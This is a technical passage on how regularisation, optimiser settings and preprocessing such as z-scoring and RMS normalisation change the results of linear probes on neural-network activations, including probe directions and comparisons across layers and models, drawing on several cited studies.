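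When a boundary separates the classes, logistic regression without a penalty has no best finite weights, because doubling all the weights and the offset lowers the loss further. As Beck and colleagues explain, the direction of the weights still settles down under gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the loss. The boundary approaches the maximum-margin boundary, the one farthest from the nearest training examples. Distance depends on the units of each dimension, so rescaling changes the result. Pahde and colleagues' proof assumes that a best probe exists, so it doesn't cover this case.

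The simplest case has one training example per class, the setting in which *GENEB*'s rankings barely changed with the penalty. The boundary then lies halfway between the two examples, so the probe assigns a new example to the class of whichever is closer. Suppose the training examples are A = (0, 0) and B = (10, 2), and the new one is (12, −1). Its squared distance is 145 from A and 13 from B, so the raw probe assigns it to B's class. Z-scoring over the two training examples divides the first feature by 5 and the second by 1. The squared distances become 6.76 and 9.16, so the probe now assigns it to A's class. Both probes classify their training data perfectly, and no choice of λ would make them agree on the new example.

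### Probes that stop too early

The optimiser, which searches for the best weights, can also make results depend on scale. The loss curves more steeply along wide dimensions, in proportion to their variance. For the two features above, the curvatures differ by a factor of about 1,000 to 2,500, depending on whether the variance includes the gap between the classes. In gradient descent, a step small enough to be stable for feature 1 is far too small for feature 2, whose weight needs thousands of steps to reach its best value. The first step from zero weights goes in the direction of the mean difference, so a probe whose training stops early resembles the raw mean-difference probe, which has 54% accuracy.

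Some optimisers, such as the widely used AdamW, adapt the step size for each weight. This helps when dimensions have different scales, but it also limits how much a weight can change in each step to roughly the learning rate. Small activations need large weights, so training may end before the weights are large enough.

In *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes*, Johny and Sankoorikal (2026) checked a claim that extra training on unlabelled brain recordings greatly improves how well probes detect seizures from a model's activations. They found that undertrained probes had inflated several results. The largest reported gains disappeared once they started the extra training from the pretrained weights, which the published code did not do by default, and read the activations from the right place. Smaller gains remained for one model, BIOT,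 when they trained probes on its raw activations for ten passes through the data at a fixed learning rate.

They then retrained the probes on the same activations. This time they tried 30 combinations of learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), allowed up to 500 passes, and used validation data to decide when to stop. The table shows the gain from the extra training in points of AUC, the percentage chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing scores 50 and a perfect probe scores 100.

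| Recordings | Gain, fixed recipe | Gain, tuned probes |
|---|---|---|
| CHB-MIT | +1.9 | −0.5 |
| Siena | +9.2 | +1.7 |
| Siena, filtered | +4.1 | −0.1 |
| CHB-MIT, original split, model input rescaled | +8.8 | +0.6 |

Before the extra training, the model's activations from the Siena recordings gave an AUC of 51.3 under the fixed recipe and 73.6 with tuned probes. The activations already contained a good deal of information about seizures, but the short recipe had not extracted it. Z-scoring the activations had much the same effect as training the probe for longer. With z-scored activations and the original ten-pass recipe, the average gain from the extra training was within two points of zero in all six comparisons, which covered two models and three sets of recordings.

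Scale probably also distorted a comparison between pretrained and random networks. BIOT's activations were 3.5 to 11 times larger with random weights than with pretrained ones, and a probe trains faster on larger activations. On the original split of the CHB-MIT data, random weights scored 35.8 points higher than pretrained ones under the fixed recipe, probably helped by this faster training. With tuned probes, the lead fell to 11.4 points.

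Even the longer search may have left some probes undertrained, since 864 of the 1,010 selected probes used a learning rate or weight decay at the edge of the search range. Johny and Sankoorikal therefore fitted logistic regressions to full convergence in two of the settings. None of the eight comparisons showed a clear gain, although the widest interval included a gain of 10.8 points.

Optimisers that estimate the curvature of the loss handle uneven scales better, but they can still fail to converge. *Convergence-Aware Pareto Selection of Covariate Scaling Transformations for Markov Deterioration Hazard Models* (2026) tests one such optimiser, L-BFGS-B, on models of how bridges deteriorate. Of 40 runs with different scalings, 32 converged. Z-scoring was the only scaling that converged in every run, and its median time was less than half that of scaling by each feature's maximum or range.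 The paper attributes this to centring as well as to equal variances. A feature with a large mean acts much like a second offset, so the optimiser has to adjust that feature's weight and the real offset together.

A fixed learning rate or iteration limit can also suit some layers better than others. To guard against this, Theodoridis and colleagues z-scored the activations, tried learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.5 for each probe, and kept the one with the best validation accuracy.

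### What each recipe is invariant to

The table summarizes the effects of the penalty and the preprocessing. "Yes" means that the probe makes the same predictions after the change is applied to every activation in both the training and test data. A rotation turns all the activations together without changing their lengths or the angles between them. The entries hold for a fixed λ, no penalty on the offset, and training to convergence.

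| Recipe | Shift | Overall scale | Scale of single dimensions | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, L2 penalty | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Z-scoring, L2 penalty | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| No penalty, one best boundary | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Full whitening, L2 penalty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Per-sample L2 normalisation, L2 penalty | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The first "No" in the raw row changes to "Yes" if the researcher tunes λ over a wide enough range. The raw row's "Yes" for shifts changes to "No" if the software penalises the offset along with the weights. The z-scored row's "Yes" for shifts holds even then, because subtracting the mean removes any constant shift before training. Per-sample normalisation isn't invariant to shifts because it depends on each activation vector's distance from zero, and a shift moves the vectors relative to zero.

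Full whitening rescales the activations along their principal components, so that every direction has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated. It's the only preprocessing in the table that makes a penalised probe invariant to all four changes. But it needs many more examples than dimensions. With fewer examples than dimensions, whitening the training set puts every pair of examples the same distance apart, whatever their original arrangement.

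Penalising the scores instead of the weights also gives full invariance. Shifting, rescaling or rotating the activations doesn't change which scores a probe can produce, so a penalty on the scores doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. Beck and colleagues study such penalties, including label smoothing, a common method for keeping classifiers from becoming overconfident. For normally distributed data, they prove that the best weights point along Σ⁻¹μ, where Σ is the covariance matrix within the classes and μ is half the difference between their means. This is Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method that gives less weight to directions in which the classes vary a lot. Once there are more dimensions than examples, many sets of weights can again fit equally well, and the invariance no longer determines which one the probe learns.

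Z-scoring isn't invariant to rotation because it measures the spread along each coordinate axis. In the two-feature example, the wide and narrow directions each lie along an axis. Rotating the data by 45 degrees makes each new coordinate an equal mixture of the two features, with a standard deviation of about 35.5. Z-scoring then divides both coordinates by almost the same number, which leaves the shape of the data practically unchanged. The accuracy of the mean-difference probe after z-scoring falls from 84% on the original data to 54% on the rotated data, the same as on raw activations, although rotation preserves all the information.

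Z-scoring rescales each coordinate separately, so it can correct uneven variance only where the unevenness lines up with the network's own coordinates. In language models some of it does, because a few outlier dimensions have far more variance than the rest. Variance remains uneven across directions that combine many coordinates.

### Accuracy and direction are separate questions

Researchers often use a probe's weights as well as its accuracy. They treat the weight vector as the direction that represents a property, and call it a concept activation vector. Some then add this vector to the activations to change the model's output, which is called steering. Preprocessing can change the vector's direction even when it doesn't change the probe's predictions.

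Pahde and colleagues show this effect of rescaling with simulated data in which two classes differ only along the first axis. Suppose noise in the sample makes the best probe weights (1, 0.1), about 6 degrees away from the true direction. Multiplying the first feature by 1,000 changes the weights to (0.001, 0.1), about 89 degrees away, without changing any prediction. The difference between the class means still points along the first axis, because its first entry grows with the feature, while the probe's first weight shrinks.

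They also tested image classifiers on images where they could add or remove a concept, such as a timestamp on a photograph of skin. The change in activations between the two versions of an image gave the true direction. At every layer, the weights of a linear classifier separated the two sets of images better than the class-mean difference did, but were less aligned with the true direction. Rescaling the features brought the weights closer to the true direction, but the mean difference was more closely aligned with it under every kind of preprocessing they tried.

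Mehrafarin and Konstas measured the gap in language models with 150 probes covering 25 tasks, three layers and two models. They took activations from a model's written-out reasoning and inserted them, one at a time, into a run where the model had to answer immediately. The probes predicted whether an inserted activation would lead to the correct answer, with an average AUC of 84 for one model and 80 for the other at the main layer tested.

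The probes were trained on z-scored activations, so Mehrafarin and Konstas divided each weight by its dimension's standard deviation to express the weights in raw coordinates. They compared these rescaled weights with the activation pattern, which is the covariance of each dimension with the probe's score. The median cosine between the two was 0.30 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The pattern pointed in almost the same direction as the class-mean difference, with a median cosine of 0.99.

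Probes can be accurate even at angles this large. Suppose one dimension contains the signal plus some noise, and another contains only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, so it puts a large weight on a dimension in which the classes don't differ. Unequal variances can also produce large angles. In the two-feature example, dividing the z-scored probe's weights by σ gives (0.004, 1), while the class difference is (10, 2). The cosine between them is only 0.20, yet this probe reaches 84% accuracy, compared with 54% for the raw class difference.

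That cosine also depends on the coordinates. Before the division by σ, the same probe's weights equal the class difference, so the cosine is 1. Cosines from different papers are therefore comparable only if they were computed in the same coordinates. This is a problem when Gao and colleagues compare how stable different methods' directions are, because one method's directions stay in z-scored coordinates while the others are in raw ones.

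Probe weights also vary more with the training data than the class-mean difference does. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the two least similar versions. The median cosine similarity was 0.82 for LLaMA and 0.84 for Qwen, compared with 0.99 for the class-mean difference.

A highly accurate probe doesn't necessarily give a useful direction for steering. In Rios-Sialer and colleagues' study of short-term and long-term preferences, probes were most accurate at layer 26, but steering worked best at layers 19 to 22, so choosing the layer with the highest probe accuracy would have missed them.

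## Differences in overall scale between layers

In most current language models, activations are several times larger in late layers than in early ones. When probes are trained with the same settings at every layer, some of the differences in their results between layers can therefore come from the size of the activations.

### Why activations grow with depth

When a layer adds an update u to the residual stream h, the squared length of the result is

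‖h + u‖² = ‖h‖² + 2 h·u + ‖u‖²

An update u at right angles to the stream h adds ‖u‖² to the stream's squared length, because h·u is zero. An update that points partly along the stream adds more. The stream gets shorter only when an update points far enough against it. Figliolia and Millidge (2026) argue in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* that layers are unlikely to produce such updates consistently in a space with so many dimensions, so the length tends to increase.

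*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) works through the simplest case, in which L independent updates of length 1 add up to a vector about √L long. The residual stream would then be about four times longer after sixteen layers than after one. According to *Peri-LN* (2025), the variance of the activations grows linearly with depth before training, which matches the √L rule, but can grow exponentially once training has amplified what the layers add. Weight decay during the model's own training discourages this growth, but *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) shows that exponential growth remains possible.

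The direction of the updates also changes with depth. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* found that in Llama 3.1 70B, the updates from much of the first half of the network point slightly against the residual stream, while those from the second half mostly point along it.

Each block works on a normalised copy of the residual stream, so large activations have almost no downside when the model computes its output (*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, 2026). Their size does affect the gradients during training.

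### How much they grow

In OLMo-2 1B, Reblitz-Richardson measured an activation RMS of about 0.13 in the early layers, 1.0 in the late layers and 1.66 at the last layer. For a single prompt in another model, *GEMS* (2026) reports an activation length of 2.09 at layer 0 and 39.66 at layer 25, a 19-fold increase. The length can also grow abruptly, as in a 2-billion-parameter model where *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24.

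*Angular Steering* (2025) found that the scale of activations grew roughly exponentially across layers in all six of the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models it tested. The pattern differed even between models of the same family, so researchers have to measure the scale in each model they probe.

### What one fixed penalty does

Scaling activations by c divides the effective λ by c². In OLMo-2 1B, activations grow eightfold from the early layers to the late ones, so a fixed λ is about 64 times weaker in the late layers. At the last layer, where the RMS is nearly 13 times the early value, it is about 160 times weaker.

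The shrinkage formula for linear regression, σ²/(σ² + λ), shows how much differences in scale between layers can matter. Suppose a useful dimension has a standard deviation of 1/8 in an early layer and 1 in a late layer, and is otherwise identical.

| λ | Share of the weight left, early layer | Share of the weight left, late layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.94 | 0.999 |
| 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.91 |
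| 1 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

With λ = 0.001, the penalty affects the two layers' probes almost equally. With λ = 0.1, it removes most of the early probe's weight but leaves most of the late probe's. A curve of accuracy against depth would then partly reflect how strongly the penalty affected each probe.

Using the same penalty at every layer doesn't always favour the late layers. If the penalty only shrank every weight by the same factor, a two-class probe with balanced classes would make almost the same predictions. Accuracy changes because a strong penalty also turns the probe towards the difference between the class means. This lowers accuracy when the property lies in low-variance directions, but it can help when there are few examples and a weakly penalised probe overfits. Readers therefore can't tell from published accuracies alone whether the penalty favoured the early or the late layers.

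Comparisons between models have the same problem. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) fitted linear regression probes with an L2 penalty, weighted by λ, at the layers of 25 models. The largest activations reached about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. These extreme values come from a few outlier dimensions, so the gap in overall scale is smaller, but the same λ would still regularize the two models' probes differently. The paper's formula also adds λ to a sum over training examples instead of an average, so doubling the number of examples halves the penalty's relative strength.

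### Noise tests and the fragility study

Reblitz-Richardson ran into the scale problem while looking for a measure that keeps changing after probe accuracy levels off. In OLMo-2 1B, the probe for morally loaded words reached about 0.95 accuracy by step 4,000 and then barely improved. Reblitz-Richardson therefore added random noise to the test activations and recorded each layer's "critical noise", the lowest noise level at which the trained probe's accuracy fell below 0.6, with low values indicating a fragile layer. The noise was Gaussian and equally strong in every dimension, with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100. The study covered 37 checkpoints, saved every 1,000 steps from step 0 to step 36,000.

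Critical noise depends on the scale of the activations. Noise changes a linear probe's prediction when it moves an activation across the boundary. If all activations are eight times larger, they lie eight times farther from the equivalent boundary, so crossing it takes eight times as much noise. The layer then looks eight times more robust, even though the classes overlap as much as before.

The raw results looked like a striking difference between layers:

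| Training step | Mean accuracy | Mean critical noise | Late layers | Early layers | Late ÷ early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.942 | 18.3 | 30.0 | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.946 | 18.4 | 44.0 | 3.0 | 14.7 |
| 20,000 | 0.948 | 10.6 | 22.0 | 2.6 | 8.5 |
| 36,000 | 0.953 | 4.7 | 10.0 | 1.4 | 7.1 |

From step 10,000 on, late layers appeared 7 to 15 times more robust than early ones. The model as a whole also appeared to become more fragile as training continued.

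Reblitz-Richardson then divided the activations at each layer and checkpoint by their RMS, retrained the probes, and repeated the test. The ratio of late-layer to early-layer critical noise stayed near 2 throughout training, and at 8 of the 37 checkpoints the late, middle and early layers no longer ranked in that order. Between steps 4,000 and 36,000, mean critical noise rose from 13.8 to 15.0, whereas with the raw activations it had fallen from 18.3 to 4.7. This suggests that the activations shrank during training, while the probes' tolerance of noise relative to the activations' scale hardly changed.

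The probe for context-dependent moral meaning gave a similar result. Its raw value fell from 6.6 to 1.8, while its normalised values were 4.1 and 5.9. Reblitz-Richardson calls the normalised trend flat, although the second value is 44% higher than the first.

The remaining ratio of about 2 is weak evidence that late layers are more robust. As Reblitz-Richardson points out, dividing by the RMS gives layers the same overall size but leaves the shape of their variation unchanged, and noise of equal strength in every direction affects different shapes differently. Retraining may also have contributed. The probes had no weight penalty, but each trained for a fixed 50 passes through the data, and rescaling the activations can change the boundary a probe reaches in that time. If the boundaries had stayed the same, removing an eightfold difference in scale from a ratio of 7.1 would have left about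 0.9.

Scaling noise to the size of the activations can even reverse the apparent advantage of large activations. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) scaled noise to the length of the residual stream vector and measured how much it disrupted text that models had memorised. The models with the largest activations, in the StarCoder and Pythia families, were among the less robust, which the paper attributes to the larger absolute noise they received. A few very large coordinates may have accounted for much of the length, making the noise large relative to the smaller coordinates.

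### Three fine-tuned models

Reblitz-Richardson also used critical noise to compare three versions of OLMo-2 1B, each trained further from the step-1,000 checkpoint on a different text: fables and fairy tales, repeated moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or writing by Darwin. Peak probe accuracy was almost the same in all three, at 0.740, 0.750 and 0.750. Mean critical noise was 7.38 for the stories, 5.63 for the moral statements and 6.94 for Darwin, so the model trained on moral statements looked the most fragile.

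That model also had smaller activations, with a mean RMS of 2.21, compared with 2.42 and 2.45 for the other two. To check whether this explained the result, Reblitz-Richardson calculated critical noise directly from the probe's margins, the distances of the test examples from its boundary. For a linear probe and noise level σ, an example at distance m on the correct side stays there with probability Φ(m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging this over the examples gives the accuracy at any noise level, so the calculation doesn't need a fixed list of levels.

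| | Moral statements | Other two models |
|---|---|---|
| Critical noise, raw | 2.90 | 4.11 and 4.63 |
| Critical noise, RMS-normalised | 1.37 | 1.75 and 1.87 |

The model trained on moral statements remained the most fragile. The estimated gap between it and the model trained on stories fell by about two-thirds, from 1.34 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.47) to 0.44 (0.01 to 0.91), and the remaining gap was barely distinguishable from zero.

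However, much of that reduction is only a change of units. Dividing 1.34 by the three models' average RMS of 2.36 already gives 0.57. The other two models tolerated 42% and 60% more noise before normalisation, and 28% and 36% more after it. Differences in activation size therefore explain roughly a third of the relative gap, about what a 10% difference in RMS should produce.

An earlier attempt at the same correction gave the opposite order. It used only five noise levels, from 0.1 to 10, and recorded any layer that survived the strongest noise as 10. Such coarse levels can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose one model's two layers have true critical noise of 2.9 and 40, and another's have 3.1 and 11. The test would record 3 and 10 for the first model and 10 and 10 for the second, so the first would score lower despite its higher true average. The reversal disappeared when Reblitz-Richardson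 calculated critical noise from the margins, so the noise levels had caused it, not the models.

### Comparisons within one layer

Overall scale has little effect on comparisons between properties at one layer of one model. If probes for sentiment and grammaticality are trained on the same activations, their inputs have the same RMS, and a fixed λ regularizes both equally strongly. The choice of λ can still suit one property better than the other, but the growth of activations with depth can't create a difference between them.

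Differences in scale between layers could reorder the categories in a ranking like Bouwens's if it used the layer where each category first became decodable or reached its peak accuracy, because that order depends on comparing layers. They could not reorder the categories if the ranking used each category's accuracy at a given layer.

Reblitz-Richardson extends the exemption to comparisons of the same layer at different checkpoints and of matched layers in different architectures. The study's results contradict this for checkpoints, since dividing by the RMS removed most of the apparent change over training. The exemption is safe only when the activations being compared have similar magnitudes, which is easy to check if the RMS is reported.

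### Scaling the penalty to the layer

Researchers can also leave the activations alone and adjust the penalty. Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, did this in a study of how Qwen3-4B represents counts. Their prompts asked how often a target token appeared in a list of 256 items, and linear regression probes predicted the answer from activations at 37 points in the network. They set the penalty at each point to

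λ = λ_rel × (variance along the widest direction of the activations)

where λ_rel is a relative strength that means roughly the same thing at every layer. If the activations are c times larger, the variance and therefore λ are c² times larger, which cancels the effect of scale exactly. They tried 34 values of λ_rel, zero and 33 others from 10⁻¹² to 10⁴, and chose the layer and the penalty together by accuracy on validation data. That made 1,258 candidate probes for each random seed, so they measured final accuracy on separate prompts.

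For all three seeds, the best combination of layer and penalty was the output of the first transformer block with λ_rel = 10⁻⁷, which gave the exact count 66.6% of the time. A stronger penalty would have hidden this result, because activations for neighbouring counts lie close together and the probe needs large weights to separate them. In a further test at this layer, the shortest weight vector to reach 50% accuracy had an average length of about 1,200, while the highest accuracy, 67.1%, came at about 2,340. Removing the penalty increased the length to 3,440 and lowered accuracy to 63.3%. If activations in Qwen3-4B grow with depth as they do in other models, a fixed λ suited to its late layers could have made the best layer look poor.

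Dividing activations by their RMS, r, and using a fixed λ is equivalent to applying a penalty of λr² to the raw activations. This also cancels overall scale, but it measures scale by the average size of all entries instead of the variance in one direction. For example, if one centred layer has 1,000 uncorrelated dimensions with a variance of 1, and another has one dimension with a variance of 501 and 999 with a variance of 0.5, their RMS is almost identical. However, the method of Shaffy and colleagues makes the penalty 501 times larger in the second layer for the same λ_rel. Trying many values of λ_rel at each layer compensates for this, but using a single fixed value would not.

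The RMS has a different weakness in that it includes the mean. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) found in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* that the length of the first token's activation in Llama-3.1-8B reaches 310 times the usual size at layer 2. That token is a fixed marker at the start of every text, so its activation is the same for every example and carries no information about the label. In an average over 20 tokens, it would contribute a constant vector about 15 times as long as a typical activation. Dividing by the RMS would shrink the informative part at least 15-fold and make the penalty more than 200 times stronger at that layer. Leaving out the first token, or centring before computing the RMS, avoids this.

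Tuning an ordinary λ separately for each layer works as well as using a scaled grid if the range of values is wide enough. For an eightfold difference in activation size, the range has to cover almost two extra powers of ten. If the best value is at the edge of the range, the layer may need a λ outside it. This is less likely with a scaled grid, because its range changes with the size of the activations.

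Adjusting the penalty doesn't help with noise tests, where the noise has to match the layer's scale. It also doesn't help a probe that stops training too early, whereas dividing by the RMS gives the optimiser inputs of similar size at every layer. None of these methods evens out differences between dimensions within a layer.

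## Z-scoring each dimension

Z-scoring removes differences in scale between the dimensions within each layer, as well as between layers. It reversed the ranking of layers or models in some studies and changed almost nothing in others.

### Outlier dimensions

Outlier dimensions in a language model can have an unusual mean as well as an unusual variance. Massive activations are single values that are extremely large at particular tokens. They often occur in outlier dimensions, since a dimension with massive activations at some tokens and ordinary values at others has a very large variance.

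The largest activation values differ greatly between models. In Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2 7B, they grow gradually with depth to 30 or 40 in the final layers, far below the 8,000 that Li and Subramani recorded in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Li and Subramani also counted how many principal components (the directions in which activations vary most) cover a given share of the variance. In the middle layers of models with very large values, one or two components cover 50% to 90% of it, while in models without them it takes hundreds of components at every depth. This concentration appears in GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, where it ends in the last layers, but not in BERT, Gemma, Llama or OLMo-2.

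If one dimension out of 1,500 has 90% of the variance, its standard deviation is about 116 times that of a typical other dimension. When a probe is trained on raw activations with an L2 penalty, the penalty for using that dimension is about 1/13,500 of the penalty for using a typical one to the same effect.

The size of the outliers also depends on which tokens are in the sample. Gahtan and colleagues found that the first token's activation in Llama-3.1-8B was up to 310 times the usual length, while Li and Subramani reported a maximum of 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. The figures probably differ because Li and Subramani recorded activations only at words, and the first token in Llama 3 is a fixed marker. GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 ordinarily add no such marker, so their first token can be a word and enter the sample. The first token alone may therefore explain part of the difference between model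 families. In the same models, the outliers could be much smaller for a probe that reads only the last token of each prompt.

### Why one pipeline can treat two models differently

Suppose two layers each have 1,500 uncorrelated, centred dimensions, and a researcher divides each layer by its RMS so that the variances average 1. In the even layer, every dimension has a variance of 1. In the outlier layer, one dimension has 90% of the total variance, which leaves the others with a variance of about 0.1. The shrinkage formula for linear regression then gives the share of each unpenalised weight that remains:

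| λ | Even layer, every dimension | Outlier layer, widest dimension | Outlier layer, other dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | over 0.999 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | over 0.999 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | over 0.999 | 0.09 |

If the property is in the ordinary dimensions, the same λ penalises it about ten times more heavily in the outlier layer. Dividing by the RMS causes this difference, and z-scoring avoids it. The RMS of the outlier layer mostly reflects one dimension, so dividing by it makes all the others small. If the ordinary dimensions had the same variance in both layers before scaling, a probe on raw activations would shrink their weights equally.

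A linear probe can be accurate even when the activations contain outliers. Li and Subramani trained probes to predict a word's grammatical form, such as plural or past tense, and don't mention standardising the activations. Halfway through the network, accuracy was 0.959 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.974 for Llama-3-8B, even though the largest values in Qwen's middle layers were hundreds of times as large as those in Llama.

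Probes for word identity differed more, with accuracies of 0.610 and 0.796 at the same depth. Outliers alone don't explain that gap. Pythia 6.9B also shows the collapse to a few components but scored 0.865, while Gemma-2-2B, which doesn't show it, scored 0.694.

Li and Subramani's fitting method probably helped. They calculated the weights directly from a formula, so no probe could stop training too early. Their λ of 0.01 is also tiny compared with a sum over all training examples, at least for dimensions with appreciable variance.

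### Late layers that only looked degraded

Z-scoring made a much larger difference in an older study of language models. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, examined cosine similarity, which researchers had used to judge how well each layer represents the meanings of words. The cosine similarity of activations u and v is a sum over dimensions,

Σ u_j v_j / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

so each dimension's contribution can be read off separately. Timkey and van Schijndel averaged these contributions over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia, for GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. Each model had 768 dimensions.

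In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, a single dimension accounted for 99.0% and 99.6% of the average similarity. The largest share in Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, was 3.1%. In XLNet's last layer, the dominant dimension had a mean of 180, while the others averaged close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. The dominant dimension therefore contributes about 32,400 to the squared length of a typical activation, while the other 767 together contribute about 460.

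A dimension with a large but constant value would raise all similarities by a similar amount and mostly preserve their order. To test for this, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top dimension and recalculated the similarities. The new values explained only 2.8% of the variance in the old ones in XLNet's last layer and 4.6% in layer 11 of BERT, so one dimension had largely determined which tokens counted as similar.

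With z-scored activations, similarities in the late layers of these models matched people's judgements of how similar two words are as well as those in the middle layers did, or better. Earlier work had found little or no correlation with these judgements in the final layers, so the late layers seemed to have lost information about word meaning. Timkey and van Schijndel repeated the comparison with z-scoring on four sets of human judgements, covering 4,577 word pairs in all. The correlation rose in almost every layer, except for early layers of BERT.

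In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, centring removed the large means, but one to three dimensions still had so much variance that they determined the similarities.

This result comes from cosine similarity rather than a trained probe, so it doesn't show that z-scoring would reverse a probe's ranking of layers. A dimension's influence on cosine similarity depends entirely on its values, whereas a trained probe can learn to give almost no weight to a dimension whose values vary widely but don't help it classify. The result applies more directly to methods that take their weights straight from the activations, such as cosine-similarity probes and mean-difference probes.

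Z-scoring may still matter for trained probes because the outlier dimensions in all four models were especially sensitive to full stops, to the first position in the text, or to both. Setting the dominant dimensions to zero in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet barely changed the model's predictions. If one category of prompts ends in full stops more often than another, a penalised probe on raw activations could use this difference with very little penalty. The category would then look easy to decode for a reason unrelated to its content. Z-scoring would remove the advantage of the lower penalty, but the probe could still use the punctuation cue.

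### Vision models that changed places

The clearest case of z-scoring changing a ranking of trained probes comes from computer vision. In *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*, Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024) compared 26 image models trained on unlabelled images. They trained linear probes on each model with and without batch normalisation, which in effect z-scores each dimension within each batch of training images.

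They report that normalisation greatly helped models with "unscaled" features, such as SimSiam and MaskFeat, and neither helped nor harmed others, such as DINO. The table gives results for four of the models on two tasks, recognising everyday objects (Caltech-256) and telling bird species apart (CUB). The figures are percentages of images classified correctly, with each model's rank among the four in brackets.

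| Model | Objects, raw | Objects, normalised | Birds, raw | Birds, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 70.4 (1) | 79.9 (3) | 18.9 (1) | 37.1 (3) |
| MoCo v2 | 39.0 (2) | 84.0 (1) | 13.0 (2) | 45.6 (2) |
| Jigsaw | 29.2 (3) | 42.4 (4) | 5.1 (4) | 7.8 (4) |
| SimSiam | 7.8 (4) | 83.9 (2) | 9.6 (3) | 48.6 (1) |

Among these four models, the raw and normalised rankings correlate at ρ = 0 for objects and 0.2 for birds. The correlation across all 26 models would probably be higher, because normalisation makes little difference to some of them. But the changes here are far too large to be noise. Normalisation raises SimSiam's accuracy on objects by 76 points, moving it from last place to within 0.1 points of first.

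Marks and colleagues also classified images by k-nearest neighbours. For MoCo v2 on the object task, nearest neighbours scored 70.4% on raw activations and 70.2% on z-scored ones, while the linear probe went from 39.0% to 84.0%. This suggests that the raw probe did not do badly because a few outlier dimensions dominated the activations. Those dimensions would also have dominated the distances between images, so z-scoring should have changed the nearest-neighbour result.

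Poor training is a more likely cause. Marks and colleagues used the same training recipe for every model, so a learning rate that suited one model's activations could be far too low for another's. The gain for MoCo v2 was also much smaller on ImageNet (from 60.0% to 70.4%), a far larger dataset on which probes train for many more steps. If this explanation is right, dividing all of MoCo v2's activations by a single number, or tuning the learning rate, might have produced much of the gain without z-scoring.

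Normalisation also made the two evaluation methods agree more closely. With normalised activations, linear probes and nearest neighbours ranked the 26 models almost identically on ImageNet (ρ = 0.99). With raw activations, the scores of nine of the ResNet-50 models give ρ = 0.88. Most of the disagreement comes from SimSiam, which ranks fifth of the nine by nearest neighbours and eighth by linear probe. Without SimSiam, ρ is 0.98. One badly trained probe can therefore make two methods appear to disagree more widely than they do.

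### Cases where z-scoring hardly mattered

*LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found "virtually identical" performance with and without z-scoring. Liu and colleagues used a classifier on a language model's activations at the first token of its answer to a factual question to predict whether the answer would be correct. Across six models and two sets of questions, the best layers gave accuracies between 67% and 80%. They concluded that the classifier is robust to the absolute size of the activations.

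That is true, but their choice of classifier almost guarantees it. They used a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Each tree sorts examples by a series of yes-or-no tests on single dimensions, such as whether dimension 212 is above 3.4. Z-scoring changes the threshold to (3.4 − μ)/σ, but the same examples fall on each side of it. Every split available on the raw activations is also available on the z-scored ones, so the results can differ only through random variation in training. The comparison is therefore not evidence about how z-scoring affects linear probes, because their penalty and training both depend on scale.

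*On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) is more directly relevant, because concept activation vectors are the weights of linear probes. It examines how much such a vector varies between repetitions. To find a direction for "striped", for example, researchers train a classifier to separate pictures of striped things from N randomly chosen pictures. A different random choice gives a somewhat different direction.

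Wenkmann and Garreau proved that, under mild assumptions, the variance of the weights falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. They checked this for N between 10 and 300 on images, text, tables, and combined images and text. At each N they computed 50 vectors and added up the variance of their entries, and they repeated this ten times. The variance fell at roughly the predicted rate throughout. Changing the feature normalisation mainly changed the constant in front of 1/N, as did changing the layer, the penalty or the optimiser.

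If the variance is a/N and one kind of preprocessing doubles the constant a, a researcher needs twice as many random examples to get equally stable weights. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore advise recalculating the number of examples for each new layer and implementation.

The constants are also hard to compare between preprocessing methods, because the measure depends on the units of the weights. Multiplying all activations by ten divides the weights of an unpenalised probe by ten and their variance by 100, although the predictions vary exactly as much as before. Measuring the angle between repeated vectors would remove the effect of overall scale, but not the effect of rescaling each dimension separately.

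The 1/N result describes how quickly repeated vectors settle around a common limit. It does not show that raw and z-scored activations lead to the same direction. With an L2 penalty, the limit depends on the scale of each dimension, so the two pipelines could each give very stable directions that point different ways.

### Which methods depend on scale

These results conflict much less when the methods are grouped by the kinds of scaling that can affect them. In the table, "yes" means the change can alter predictions. The linear probes have an unpenalised offset.

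| Method | All dimensions larger by the same factor | A large constant added to one dimension | One dimension much wider than the rest |
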